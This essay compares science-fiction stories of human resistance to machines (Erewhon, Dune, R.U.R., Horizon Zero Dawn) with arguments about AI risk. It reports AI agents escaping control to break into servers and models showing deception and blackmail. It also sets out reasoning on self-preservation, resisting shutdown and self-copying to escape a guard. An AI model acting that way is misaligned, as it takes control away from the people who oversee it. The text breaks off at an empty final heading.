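# Human Resistance to Advanced AI in Science Fiction

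## What these stories are about and what the argument for AI risk says

Science fiction often depicts human resistance to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with people trying to survive, stop or overthrow machines that can outthink or outproduce them. The subject is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned machinery for fear of what it might become. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave science fiction the word "robot", manufactured workers revolt and kill almost all of humanity. The best-known modern examples are the films *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). In 2025, some writers who study the dangers of AI published stories meant to show how machines could take control in reality.

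The machines in all these works are fictional, but some researchers and heads of AI companies argue that people may soon build machines of comparable power and lose control of them. A reader can therefore compare the stories with this argument and see where they differ.

### Resistance stories and AI takeover

A *resistance story* is one in which people oppose a machine that rules them, is destroying them or may later do either. The machine can be a single computer, a network or an army of robots. The definition covers future threats so that it includes *Erewhon*, whose people act before any machine has harmed them.

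Many stories about dangerous machines fall outside this definition because too little is at stake. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew before the surviving astronaut shuts it down, but the danger is confined to one ship and ends with HAL. *Westworld* (1973), in which the robots of an amusement park start killing the visitors, is on a similar scale. Stories about robots who seek rights differ in another way. The robot in Isaac Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* (1976) spends two centuries trying to win legal recognition as a human being and has no ambition to rule anyone. According to TV Tropes, a reader-written catalogue of storytelling conventions, Asimov spoke of "Robots-as-Menace" and "Robots-as-Pathos" and placed his own work between them, with robots as sensible tools that sensible people build for practical purposes. Resistance stories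 belong to the menace group and involve a threat to a whole society. A few works combine the two. The robots of *R.U.R.* have a grievance as well as an army, but the play counts as a resistance story because its human characters are fighting for the survival of their species.

*AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, decide what happens to the world. It can happen without a war or even an objection. In several Asimov stories, a computer called Multivac comes to run human affairs and people do not resent it. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe a less dramatic route in a passage reproduced in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, in which machines become the more competitive choice for one job after another, in the economy and in decision-making, until people have little influence left, even though no machine set out to seize power.

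Official documents tend to use the term "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Computer Weekly reported that the review concluded that AI systems could not yet bring about such a scenario, and that the evidence did not show when or how they might. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI reached the internet and spent days breaking into another company's servers. People lost control of those agents for a time but kept the power to decide what happens to the world, so the episode falls well short of a takeover.

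### The argument in two steps

The argument for AI risk, in its shortest form, is that machines may become more capable than people and may not share people's goals. If both are true of the same machines, their goals will sometimes conflict with people's, and the more capable side will usually get its way. The argument needs both claims, because a very capable machine that shared its users' goals would be a great help to them, and people could switch off a weak machine with strange goals.

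Both claims appear in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. The page makes a stronger claim about goals, that those of sufficiently capable AIs are *likely* to diverge from human ones in important ways. 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to people worried about such dangers, breaks the case into five claims in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which attacks the argument, lists the six claims in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version: that powerful AI systems acting on plans of their own will become possible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive,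 that some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people, that this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, and that such an outcome would be a catastrophe. The two-claim version is open to fewer objections than these longer ones, but it also proves less. Because both of its claims say only what "may" happen, it gives a reason to worry but no estimate of the odds.

The claim about capability concerns *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Such an AI would diagnose a leak better than a plumber, argue over a disputed will better than a lawyer and work out a tax bill better than an accountant, though a person might still have to do the physical repair. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, also defines superintelligence by this breadth, which excludes AlphaGo,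 a program that surpassed people at the board game Go but could do nothing else. The system it describes would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. According to the report, current models already exceed people in many respects but are not yet general enough to match an ordinary person across the full range of tasks. A signatory of an October 2025 statement calling for a halt to superintelligence research pointed out in Asia Times that building superintelligence is nevertheless a declared aim of leading AI companies.

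AI could be dangerous well below that bar. The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, and these systems could still be bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from what its makers or users want. A "goal" is whatever result the system's behaviour steers towards, whether or not the system has feelings. Thorstad describes an experimental agent whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of unwatered tomato plants it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head. This happened because the designers had measured the wrong thing, not because the agent was malicious. Misalignment also comes in degrees. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be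 misaligned, Thorstad observes, but nobody would need to fight it. The argument for AI risk requires much worse misalignment, in which an AI's other goals outweigh whatever importance it gives to people keeping control of their future.

One of the main disputes is whether anyone would build such a machine. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant machine could have no final aim beyond calculating the digits of pi. He claimed only that such a machine is possible, which leaves open how likely it is. Thorstad replies that modern language models, the systems behind chatbots, understand human values rather well. He told one of them, GPT-4o, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research.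 It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old picture of a genie that takes every wish literally. It is weaker evidence about how a model would act, because recognising the right answer in conversation is different from acting on it when there is something to gain by doing otherwise. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists deception and blackmail among the behaviours that AI models have already shown.

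### Why different goals might lead to conflict

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay running, gather resources and remove threats. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which few people want to do but people with all kinds of ambitions do anyway, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way. A machine built to calculate pi will calculate more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even though it places no value on its own existence. More computers mean more digits, so it also has a reason to acquire computers, energy and raw materials. People might switch it off, and their bodies and surroundings contain matter it could use. Bostrom concludes that if such a machine came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would change at once. The argument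 does not require the machine to hate people or to "wake up". Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, fits the pattern to the extent that it turns on people who threaten to shut it down.

Thorstad objects that people do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that writers on AI risk tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third leads to catastrophe, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Amodei takes the danger seriously but is also unconvinced that power-seeking is inevitable.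 He says the theory assumes a machine with one narrow goal, whereas real models acquire a complex mix of humanlike motives from training on human writing. He worries instead that some of the strange behaviours that training produces will be persistent, coherent and destructive.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much about an agent whose final goals are unknown. He concludes that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This matters for fiction because it ties a machine's motive to its strength, and a machine that would probably lose a fight may have little reason to start one.

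### The capability gap

The *capability gap* is how far a machine exceeds its human opponents in thinking, speed, numbers, production or knowledge. A machine can be ahead in some of these without being ahead in all of them.

| Gap | Where a machine might lead | What could hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Better than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, in Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" | Abilities can be uneven, superhuman at one task and poor at the next |
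| Speed | Roughly 10 to 100 times human speed (Amodei) | The physical world, and other software, respond at their own pace |
| Numbers | Millions of copies (Amodei), each with the original's memories (Genewein and colleagues) | Every running copy needs computing power |
| Production | Control of existing robots and laboratories, perhaps designs for new ones (Amodei) | It has no body of its own |
| Knowledge of the opponent | Memory of large parts of the internet, and so of much that people have written about themselves (Genewein and colleagues) | People hold its code and can halt or copy it, though they understand its workings poorly |

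A machine that thinks a hundred times faster than a human can do more than three months of human thinking in a day, but its speed doesn't make a delivery arrive any sooner.

Suppose that such a machine runs on one computer in a locked room, with a night guard outside. It is far ahead of the guard in thinking and speed. It is behind in production, since it can't move physical objects, and in numbers, since the guard can telephone for help. The machine has read far more than the guard, but only the guard knows where the circuit breaker is. If shutting off the power is enough to stop the machine, the guard wins. Now suppose that the machine has a network connection and has copied itself to ten thousand other computers before the guard notices. Shutting off the power in that room no longer stops it. A lead in one respect can produce a lead in another, so a gap that looks survivable at the start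 of a story may not stay that way.

### Plots need an opponent whom people can fight

A plot about resistance needs characters whose choices make a difference, so it needs a machine that people can hurt, trick, outlast or at least delay. According to the argument for AI risk, people would have no useful way to resist a machine that was far enough ahead of them in everything that matters, so a faithful story about them would be very short. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and mathematics limit every intelligent system. But a machine could be subject to those limits and still defeat people, just as a chess grandmaster is subject to the laws of physics and still beats every beginner.

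These stories conflict most sharply with the argument for AI risk when writers on the subject assume an overwhelming machine, as they often have. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic analyses rely heavily on the idea that the AIs could take over the world very easily, by many different routes. Without that assumption, the machine's choice is more complicated, because an attempt could fail, and a failed attempt would presumably alert everyone. Resistance makes sense, in fiction and perhaps outside it, against a machine that is strong enough to threaten humanity but not strong enough to be certain of success. Many stories present their machine as unbeatable but then give it only this intermediate strength. Whether that makes the films bad guides to the real danger is a separate question. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that fiction is no evidence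 in either direction.

Four questions bring out how a particular work deals with the problem.

1. **How large is the capability gap, and in what?** A computer that has read every military manual but commands no factories is a different enemy from a slow-witted army that can replace its losses overnight.
2. **Why does the machine not win at once?** The reason may lie in a gap where the machine trails, or in its goals, if it has some use for living people. Sometimes there is no reason except that the author needs a second act.
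3. **What do people do?** They may ban machines before any has become dangerous, or hide, fight, sabotage, bargain or try to persuade. Some of these depend on the machine's weaknesses and some on its goals.
4. **What decides the outcome?** This need not be anything that people did. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the ancestor of many later invasion stories, the British army fights the Martians and loses, and then bacteria kill the Martians.

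## Erewhon and Dune: destroying the machines before they win

One way for humans to avoid losing to machines is to destroy them before they become superior. Samuel Butler set out the reasoning for this in the 1860s. A century later, Frank Herbert set his novel *Dune* (1965) in a future where such a campaign succeeded long ago and computers are forbidden.

### Butler's argument

*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, says Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". The letter, which also appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. Butler argues that people play the role of natural selection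 by keeping and improving the machines that serve them best. He thinks machines are advancing so much faster than any animal that people will in time become "the inferior race". He expects machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, because machines will still need someone to feed and repair them. He nevertheless calls for immediate "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves.

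Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, Butler gave a longer version of the argument to a fictional professor, whose "Book of the Machines" persuades a whole country. The professor admits that no existing machine is dangerous, but he is frightened by how quickly machines are changing and sees no prospect of human minds or bodies improving nearly as fast. He argues that people can stop the machines only while people are stronger, so they should act at once, even though this means destroying harmless machines.

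He then answers the objection that machines can't reproduce. He replies that red clover can't either without the help of a bumblebee, and that people may do for machines what the bee does for clover. Others object that machines are only servants, and that people will scrap any that stop being useful. The professor answers that people already depend on machines to survive. He argues that if they lost every tool, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, they would die out within six weeks. He adds that no one can safely opt out, because people who neglect their machines fall behind those who don't.

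The professor has most trouble with the objection that life as the machines' domestic animals might be comfortable, and that the change would come too slowly for anyone to feel it, with no open clash. He has no real answer, and says only that he shrinks with horror from the thought that anything could surpass his race. Much of his case therefore rests on the value of remaining in charge, and it would not persuade a reader who cared only about comfort. The future he fears is close to the gradual loss of influence that "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) describes.

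The professor in *Erewhon* notes that machines already calculate more accurately than people and never tire, but they cope badly with anything unexpected and rely on people to fuel them and to make new machines. The machines could not resist a decision to destroy them, so the only resistance comes from other people.

Butler probably did not mean all this as a warning. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, a 2025 summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that he publicly embraced the letter's position later in life. But in his preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Butler calls the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", and denies only that Darwin was their target. His narrator thinks the Erewhonians are far too ready to sacrifice common sense to logic. Butler also wrote the opposing case. A second Erewhonian author argues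 that machines are extra limbs, so that a spade is a longer forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. On this view, machines are not a rival species, and destroying them is closer to amputation. The same author observes that the rich own far more of these limbs than the poor do, an inequality that became central in *Dune*.

### The war and the ban in Erewhon

The professor asks his country to destroy every improvement of the previous three hundred years. The Erewhonians argue for several years over a mangle used by washerwomen, then settle on 271 years, which is barely long enough to condemn it. A reaction follows and nearly succeeds. Machinists and anti-machinists fight a civil war that is said to have halved the population, and the victorious anti-machinists wipe out all opposition. They win with the help of machines, using every known military improvement and inventing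 several new weapons. Afterwards they wreck the complicated machines and burn the engineers' workshops and all books on mechanics.

Under the new law, anyone who invents something counts as having typhus, and illness is a crime in Erewhon. When the narrator arrives four or five centuries later, a former railway has become a road and people hunt with crossbows. Nobody has broken the law for so long that the authorities can be lenient, so they forgive him for owning a watch, which they want for a museum.

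Alan Turing, who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, may have taken the forecast in *Erewhon* more seriously than its author did. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way that *Erewhon* mentions.

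### What Dune says about the Butlerian Jihad

In Herbert's Dune, the Butlerian Jihad, or Great Revolt, took place thousands of years before the story begins. According to Sci Phi Journal, a science fiction magazine, the name alludes to Samuel Butler. The novel's glossary entry, which the magazine reprints in full, describes a 93-year crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots." The crusade left behind a religious commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

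The novel says little about what provoked the revolt, but an early scene gives a reason. An old woman of the Bene Gesserit, an order with extraordinary mental and physical training, tells the young hero Paul Atreides that people once handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free. But it only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them", so the enslavers in her account are human. When Paul quotes the commandment, she says it should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind, which suggests that she objects to the imitation of thought and not to calculation itself.

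Herbert's other writing suggests the same. In a 1968 newspaper article, partly reproduced in O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, Herbert imagined a history book from 2068 describing a bloody revolt at the turn of the century. Computer records had been used to persecute people with unpopular opinions, and the rebels destroyed most of the computers. *Dune notes*, an online collection of passages with commentary, quotes a book about home computers in which Herbert writes that the idea of computer intelligence defeating human intelligence "makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen". In one of the later *Dune* novels, a character with inherited memories of the revolt in that series says it was aimed at "a machine-attitude as much as the machines".

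The machines in *Dune* are more than tools. The glossary includes conscious robots among the enemy, and another passage says that an artificial intelligence once "guided" humanity. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* goes beyond the text of the first novel when it describes a ruling class of technocrats presiding over all aspects of society. In a later volume, a character has a vision of seeking machines hunting down the last people in their burrows, but this is a possible future and not the origin of the Jihad.

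Without computers, people have to do the work themselves, and O'Reilly describes three groups trained to do it. Mentats are human computers who store data and calculate probabilities. The navigators of the Spacing Guild, which has a monopoly on interstellar travel, use mathematics and a drug called melange to foresee a safe course. The Bene Gesserit rely on trained perception instead of instruments. The old woman tells Paul that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop, but the results are uneven. Baron Harkonnen, the novel's villain, complains that his Mentat is efficient but emotional, makes mistakes and consumes too much melange, and he remarks that the ancients with their thinking machines may have had the right idea.

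### How the prequels change the danger

Between 2002 and 2004, Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson published three novels about the revolt: *The Butlerian Jihad*, *The Machine Crusade* and *The Battle of Corrin*. In their version, the last free humans fight an AI called Omnius, which has enslaved much of humanity. Human forces finally defeat its armies.

The change widens the gap in capability between the humans and their enemy. People can kill, bribe or win over a man who owns obedient computers, and his machines have no ambitions beyond his. Omnius makes its own plans and commands armies, so the story has to explain why it has not already won. It does this by starting with some people still outside Omnius's reach. The story also reverses Butler's timing. His professor has to persuade a comfortable country to destroy its machines before they have harmed anyone, which would make a war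 against them unnecessary. The people fighting Omnius need no persuading, and the ban comes only after they have won.

*Dune notes* argues that the prequels contradict the original books. In one of its examples, Paul's sister Alia, who has inherited memories from the time of the Jihad, wishes for a "compliant" machine to advise her because nobody could ever distrust a machine. That would be a strange wish for someone who remembered Omnius. In another example, Herbert attributes the revolt to "mob motivation", which people do not need when they are fighting for survival. This example is weaker, because a war of survival can also inflame a mob, but together the passages make it hard to reconcile Omnius with Herbert's text.

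### Would prohibition work?

A ban has to bind everyone who could build the machines. Erewhon manages this because it is a single country isolated behind a mountain range. The professor argues that people who neglect their machines fall behind, which implies that countries do too, but Erewhon's isolation hides this weakness. At the end of the novel, the narrator plans to return by ship and carry Erewhonians off to work on sugar plantations in Queensland. He expects little trouble because they have no gunpowder. In Dune, Herbert avoids the problem of neighbours by extending the ban to all known humanity, which takes two generations of chaos in the story.

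Destroying machines would do the least harm while they are still weak, but the case for it then depends on a forecast that many people will reject. By the time the danger is obvious, society may be unable to live without them. Butler makes both points. His professor argues that because steam power has allowed the population to grow, suddenly taking it away would be like doubling the number of people without adding any food.

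Someone must also decide which machines to forbid. The Erewhonians decide by age, which is easy to check but has little to do with danger, as the ban on the mangle shows. The commandment in *Dune* comes closer to describing what people fear, but it is vague. Nobody can say exactly how much a device may resemble a mind, and the Ixians, who specialise in technology, make machines that test the limit. Nobles own fencing machines that faintly recall the old immorality.

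Destroying the evidence is not enough to keep a ban in place for centuries. The victors in Erewhon burn the books, but later scholars find hidden fragments and work out what the machines were for. The law survives because by then nobody wants to rebuild them. In *Dune*, religion helps sustain the ban, but self-interest probably matters more, since the Mentats and the Guild would lose much of their importance if computers came back. *The Dune Encyclopedia*, a companion volume by other writers, claims that the Bene Gesserit sponsored the campaign out of a similar self-interest, because it would remove a rival means of predicting and controlling the future (extract reproduced in Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book*, 2026).

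If the original danger was that some people used machines to enslave others, the Jihad removed the machines but left would-be rulers free to dominate people by other means. In *Dune*, an emperor and great noble families rule, and everyone depends on the Guild for all travel between worlds.

### The phrase in AI politics

"Butlerian Jihad" has become a slogan for opposition to AI, with no settled meaning. In *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, Settecase (2024) answered "kind of" and suggested that people might need to shun generative AI. Interest in the sources of the phrase has grown too. In January 2025, Slashdot reported that Butler's letter was circulating again on social media after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew attention to it. Popular Science has noted that Herbert's line about men with machines was circulating there again as well.

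In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol-bomb attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (McBryde, 2026) cites a Guardian report that the man's Discord username was "Butlerian Jihadist". He had taken part in online forums connected with the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI, which distanced themselves from the attack and stressed that they advocate nonviolence. His parents described a mental health crisis, so the username is poor evidence that *Dune* inspired him. An attack by one person also has little in common with Butler's proposal, which depends on a whole country agreeing to a law.

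McBryde had predicted that the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" would become political vocabulary and lead to violence. In May 2026 he joked that the Pope had declared the jihad with a new encyclical. By September the podcast CounterVortex was using the phrase for the growing protests against AI, in *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* Its host, Bill Weinberg, welcomed the protests and credited them with some victories, but criticised other opponents of AI for "counter-productive adventurism".

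## R.U.R. and Horizon Zero Dawn: wars that humans lose

Butler's professor wanted people to destroy the machines while people were still stronger. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* and the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), nobody acts in time and the machines wipe out humanity. People keep fighting in both works, although they have no chance of winning for most of the story. In *The Terminator*, humans win a similar war.

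### Why people armed the robots

Čapek's robots are made of flesh rather than metal. On a remote island, the company Rossum's Universal Robots mixes them from an artificial living substance, a thousand at a time. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), in the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, explains that the engineer who designed them left out everything a worker doesn't need, such as happiness or a wish to play the piano. The robots look human and remember everything, but they have no desires.

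The robots are also cheap. Each costs $150 with its clothes, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workers. Harry Domin, the general manager, expects goods to become almost free, releasing everyone from poverty and drudgery. Busman, who runs the commercial side, points out that any factory that doesn't buy robots will go out of business, the same pressure Butler's professor had described.

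The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* get their weapons from people who are fighting other people. When workers in America revolt and smash the robots that have replaced them, the robots' owners and allies give the robots firearms to use against the rebels. Governments then turn robots into soldiers, and many wars follow. Ten years after the opening scene, a newspaper reports that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. In David Wyllie's translation, Domin's wife Helena stresses that people gave that order. When the last man alive asks the robots why they destroyed humanity, one begins his answer with "You gave us weapons."

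By this time women have stopped having children. Dr Gall, the company's head of research, can only say that robots have made people superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies and manufacturers keep ordering robots. The people of Erewhon fought a civil war over their machines, but in R.U.R. nobody calls for a complete halt. Gall thinks people would stone anyone who did, because having robots do the work is so convenient.

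### Whether numbers or hatred caused the revolt

Helena asked Gall to make the robots more human, hoping they would then understand people and not hate them. Over three years he secretly altered a few hundred, mainly by making them more irritable. One of them, Radius, tells her he wants to be master over people. When the revolt comes, Gall blames himself.

Busman disagrees. Gall's robots amount to about one in a million, so Busman thinks they made no difference. He blames the total number of robots, which he attributes to demand, since the managers only filled the orders they received. He says the revolt was bound to happen once robots were stronger than people.

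Busman is right about the strength of the revolt but probably wrong about its leadership. Radius commands the attack on the factory. In Wyllie's translation, Damon, another of Gall's robots, went to a firm in Le Havre, the city where robots later founded their first organisation, and ends up heading the robots' government. A few hundred leaders could do a great deal with millions of obedient followers. Without those followers, the company would have destroyed Radius in the stamping mill, as it does other defective robots. The revolt needed both the new motives of Gall's robots and the large number of ordinary ones, just as the argument for AI risk needs claims about both goals and capability.

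The play's numbers are hard to reconcile. Hallemeier, who trains the robots, says they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. That ratio fits the island, where about thirty people face a crowd that Gall puts at a hundred thousand, but it doesn't fit the whole world. If a few hundred robots are one in a million, there are a few hundred million robots in total, fewer than the number of people alive when Čapek wrote the play. The robots' jobs may matter more than their numbers. They are already the workers, sailors and soldiers, so they can seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and people who have given up work and soldiering have little to fight with.

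Superior thinking plays almost no part in the robots' victory in R.U.R. Domin says the robots have enormously developed intelligence, and Helena believes that Gall gave the robot Radius a better brain than any human's. But the robots successfully deceive the humans only once. After a week without news, the managers see the regular mail boat arrive exactly on schedule, conclude that the revolt has failed and drink to the timetable. The boat carries only leaflets, which order all robots to kill every human, preserve the factories and then return to work. Fabry, the chief engineer, remarks that robots "are great on punctuality", so they may not have intended the deception.

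### The siege and the attempts to bargain

Domin had prepared for trouble by ordering a gunboat, the *Ultimus*, six months earlier. The managers were to escape on it with old Rossum's manuscript, the only record of how to make robots. Robots last about twenty years and can't breed, so he expected them to beg for terms within a month. To prevent another united revolt, he also planned to build a factory in every country, each producing robots of a different colour and language that would hate the robots from all the other factories. But the robots seize the *Ultimus* before anyone can board it.

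The people in Domin's house barricade the stairs, and Fabry electrifies the garden railing, which kills five robots and drives the rest back. Meanwhile, the robots unload firearms from the mail boat and aim the guns of the *Ultimus* at the house. Domin had already doubted that the defenders could hold out for five minutes.

Busman then proposes a trade: the robots would get the manuscript and the factory, and everyone on the island would sail away. Each side has something the other needs to survive, but neither has much reason to trust the other. Busman privately plans to shell the factory, and the manuscript with it, as soon as the ship is at sea. The robots have orders to spare nobody and would no longer need the passengers once they had the formula. Domin rejects the trick but agrees to an honest sale, though he fears it will enslave mankind.

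He goes to fetch the manuscript and finds it gone. Helena burned both copies that morning, hoping to close the factory so that people would have children again. Gall says that working out the formula again might take years. Busman makes a last attempt to bargain with the robots, offering half a billion in banknotes and cheques, although Hallemeier had joked ten years earlier that robots would have no use for wages because nothing pleases them. As Busman hurries out, Fabry could shoot Radius from the window, but Helena, who had saved Radius from the stamping mill that morning, persuades him not to. The shot would probably have changed little, because robots everywhere had already received the order to exterminate humanity. While showing the robots the money, Busman touches Fabry's electrified railing and dies. Soon afterwards the power station falls, the last lamp goes out and the robots storm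 the house.

### The knowledge the robots destroyed

The robots spare one man, the builder Alquist. He had refused to shoot at them, but Radius says they are sparing him because he works with his hands, as robots do. They want him to build for them.

A year later, the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and run out of room for the goods they have made. They intended these for future generations, but the machines that once made robots now produce only shapeless flesh. Eight million robots have died in the year, and none will be left in twenty years. The robots offer Alquist the whole earth for the formula for making more of them, but he never knew it. One robot tells him that robots can do anything human beings show them. They can run the world's industry, but they can't rediscover the formula that one scientist had written down.

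Butler's professor compared people to the bee that fertilises red clover, because machines need people in order to reproduce. The robots in *R.U.R.* depend on people in the same way but kill them anyway, and don't act on that dependence until it is too late. Radius later says that the formula for making robots "was written down", so the robots may have expected to find it in the factory. By the logic of instrumental convergence, they should have secured it before killing anyone who might understand it.

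In the Wyllie translation, the besieged men see that the fire has doomed the robots as well. Fabry, Hallemeier and Gall reason that the robots will die out in twenty years and leave the world to any surviving people, even if these are only a few savages on a small island. This is the closest the play comes to a winning strategy, and it requires people to hide rather than fight. It fails because nobody hides well enough to survive. The robots later send ships and expeditions all over the world and find no one.

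At the end of the play, Alquist discovers that two of Gall's robots, Primus and a robot also called Helena, are each willing to die for the other. He sends them out as a new Adam and Eve, so life may continue, but it will descend from robots. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes Čapek's complaint that critics paid too much attention to the robots, when he was "much more interested in men". Much of the play reflects that interest, since before the shooting starts, people have already made most of the decisions that defeat them.

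### A swarm that makes its own soldiers

*Horizon Zero Dawn*, by Guerrilla Games, takes place in the 31st century. The player controls Aloy, a hunter in a land of human tribes and animal-like machines. As she explores ruins, she learns how an earlier civilisation ended. That civilisation lost its war before the game begins, so the player can fight a later battle that can still be won.

Ted Faro's company made the machines in that earlier war. His military robots, the Peacekeepers, could turn living matter into fuel and build copies of themselves, and at some point they stopped obeying orders. According to Digital Trends, Faro called in a former partner, the roboticist Elisabet Sobeck. She calculated that the swarm was already too large for ordinary military methods and would consume all the planet's biomass in fifteen months. Deactivation codes existed in principle, but nobody could get them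 in time.

The plot of Horizon Zero Dawn doesn't require its robots to be sentient, although Digital Trends describes them as "sentient" and says they wanted to survive like any other creature. A machine that eats, copies itself and ignores orders would be just as deadly if it felt nothing. The swarm also lacks the weakness that ruins Čapek's robots, because it needs neither humans nor a manuscript to produce its next generation.

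### What fighting a growing army achieves

These figures are illustrative and don't come from the game. Suppose that 1,000 machines double in number each month, and that defenders then destroy 30% of the doubled force. In the first month the machines grow to 2,000, the defenders destroy 600, and 1,400 remain. The force grows by a factor of 1.4 each month, so after a year there are 1,000 × 1.4¹², or about 56,700 machines. To keep the force the same size, the defenders would have to destroy half of the doubled force every month.

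| Share destroyed each month | Monthly factor | Machines after 6 months | Machines after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 64,000 | 4,096,000 |
| 30% | 1.4 | about 7,500 | about 56,700 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 0.8 | about 260 | about 70 |

Over the year, the defenders who destroy 30% eliminate about 83,500 machines, many more than are left at the end, yet they face a larger army every month. To maintain that percentage, they must destroy 600 machines in the first month and about 24,300 in the twelfth. If they could never destroy more than 600 a month, the force would exceed 1.6 million by the end of the year.

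The defenders do gain time. Unopposed, the machines reach about 4.1 million in twelve months, but if defenders destroy 30% of them each month, that takes almost twenty-five months. The example also supports Butler's case for acting early. Stopping the growth requires destroying 1,000 machines in the first month, but about 56,700 a month after a year of 30% losses. Any real force would eventually run out of materials and stop doubling, but in the game the materials include every living thing on Earth, so that limit comes too late to save anyone.

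### A war fought to buy time

Sobeck accepts that the swarm will win and proposes Project Zero Dawn, in which an AI called GAIA will keep working after everyone is dead. According to BreezeWiki's *Ted Faro*, a copy of a fan-written encyclopedia page, GAIA will first deal with the swarm's deactivation codes, then make the planet habitable again, and finally restore life, including human beings. Faro is reluctant to approve the project, so Sobeck threatens to tell the world that he caused the disaster. He then pays for the whole project from his personal fortune.

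While GAIA is being built, humanity fights the swarm in an operation called Enduring Victory. The publisher's recap, PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, describes it as a war plan that mobilised the planet's civilian population. Propaganda, including a song called "Do Your Best For Zero Dawn", tells the public that Zero Dawn will save them. According to Push Square's *Horizon Zero Dawn Full Story Recap*, Zero Dawn was never meant to do this, and the only purpose of the fighting is to delay the swarm until the project is complete.

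The delay is almost too short. Horizon Wiki's *Samina Ebadji*, another fan-written page, says that the swarm overran the last strongholds before GAIA's supporting systems were ready. The soldiers had still held out long enough for the project's leaders to escape to a sealed facility, where they spent the rest of their lives finishing the work. When a faulty seal threatened to expose them to the swarm, Sobeck gave her life to protect them.

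The plan works. The robots eventually shut down and life returns, with a new generation of people who have no memory of the old world. For a long time, however, an AI decides what happens to the Earth, which makes Zero Dawn an AI takeover, though one that people designed for the benefit of their successors. In *Dune*, people respond to dangerous machines by forbidding them, whereas Sobeck's only hope is to build a better one and trust it with the future of life on Earth. Nobody will be alive to correct GAIA if its designers have made a mistake. The risk turns out to be real when a rogue AI called HADES tries to reactivate the swarm and wipe out life again. Horizon Wiki explains that GAIA created Aloy, a genetic clone of Sobeck, to stop HADES.

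### Resistance when victory is impossible

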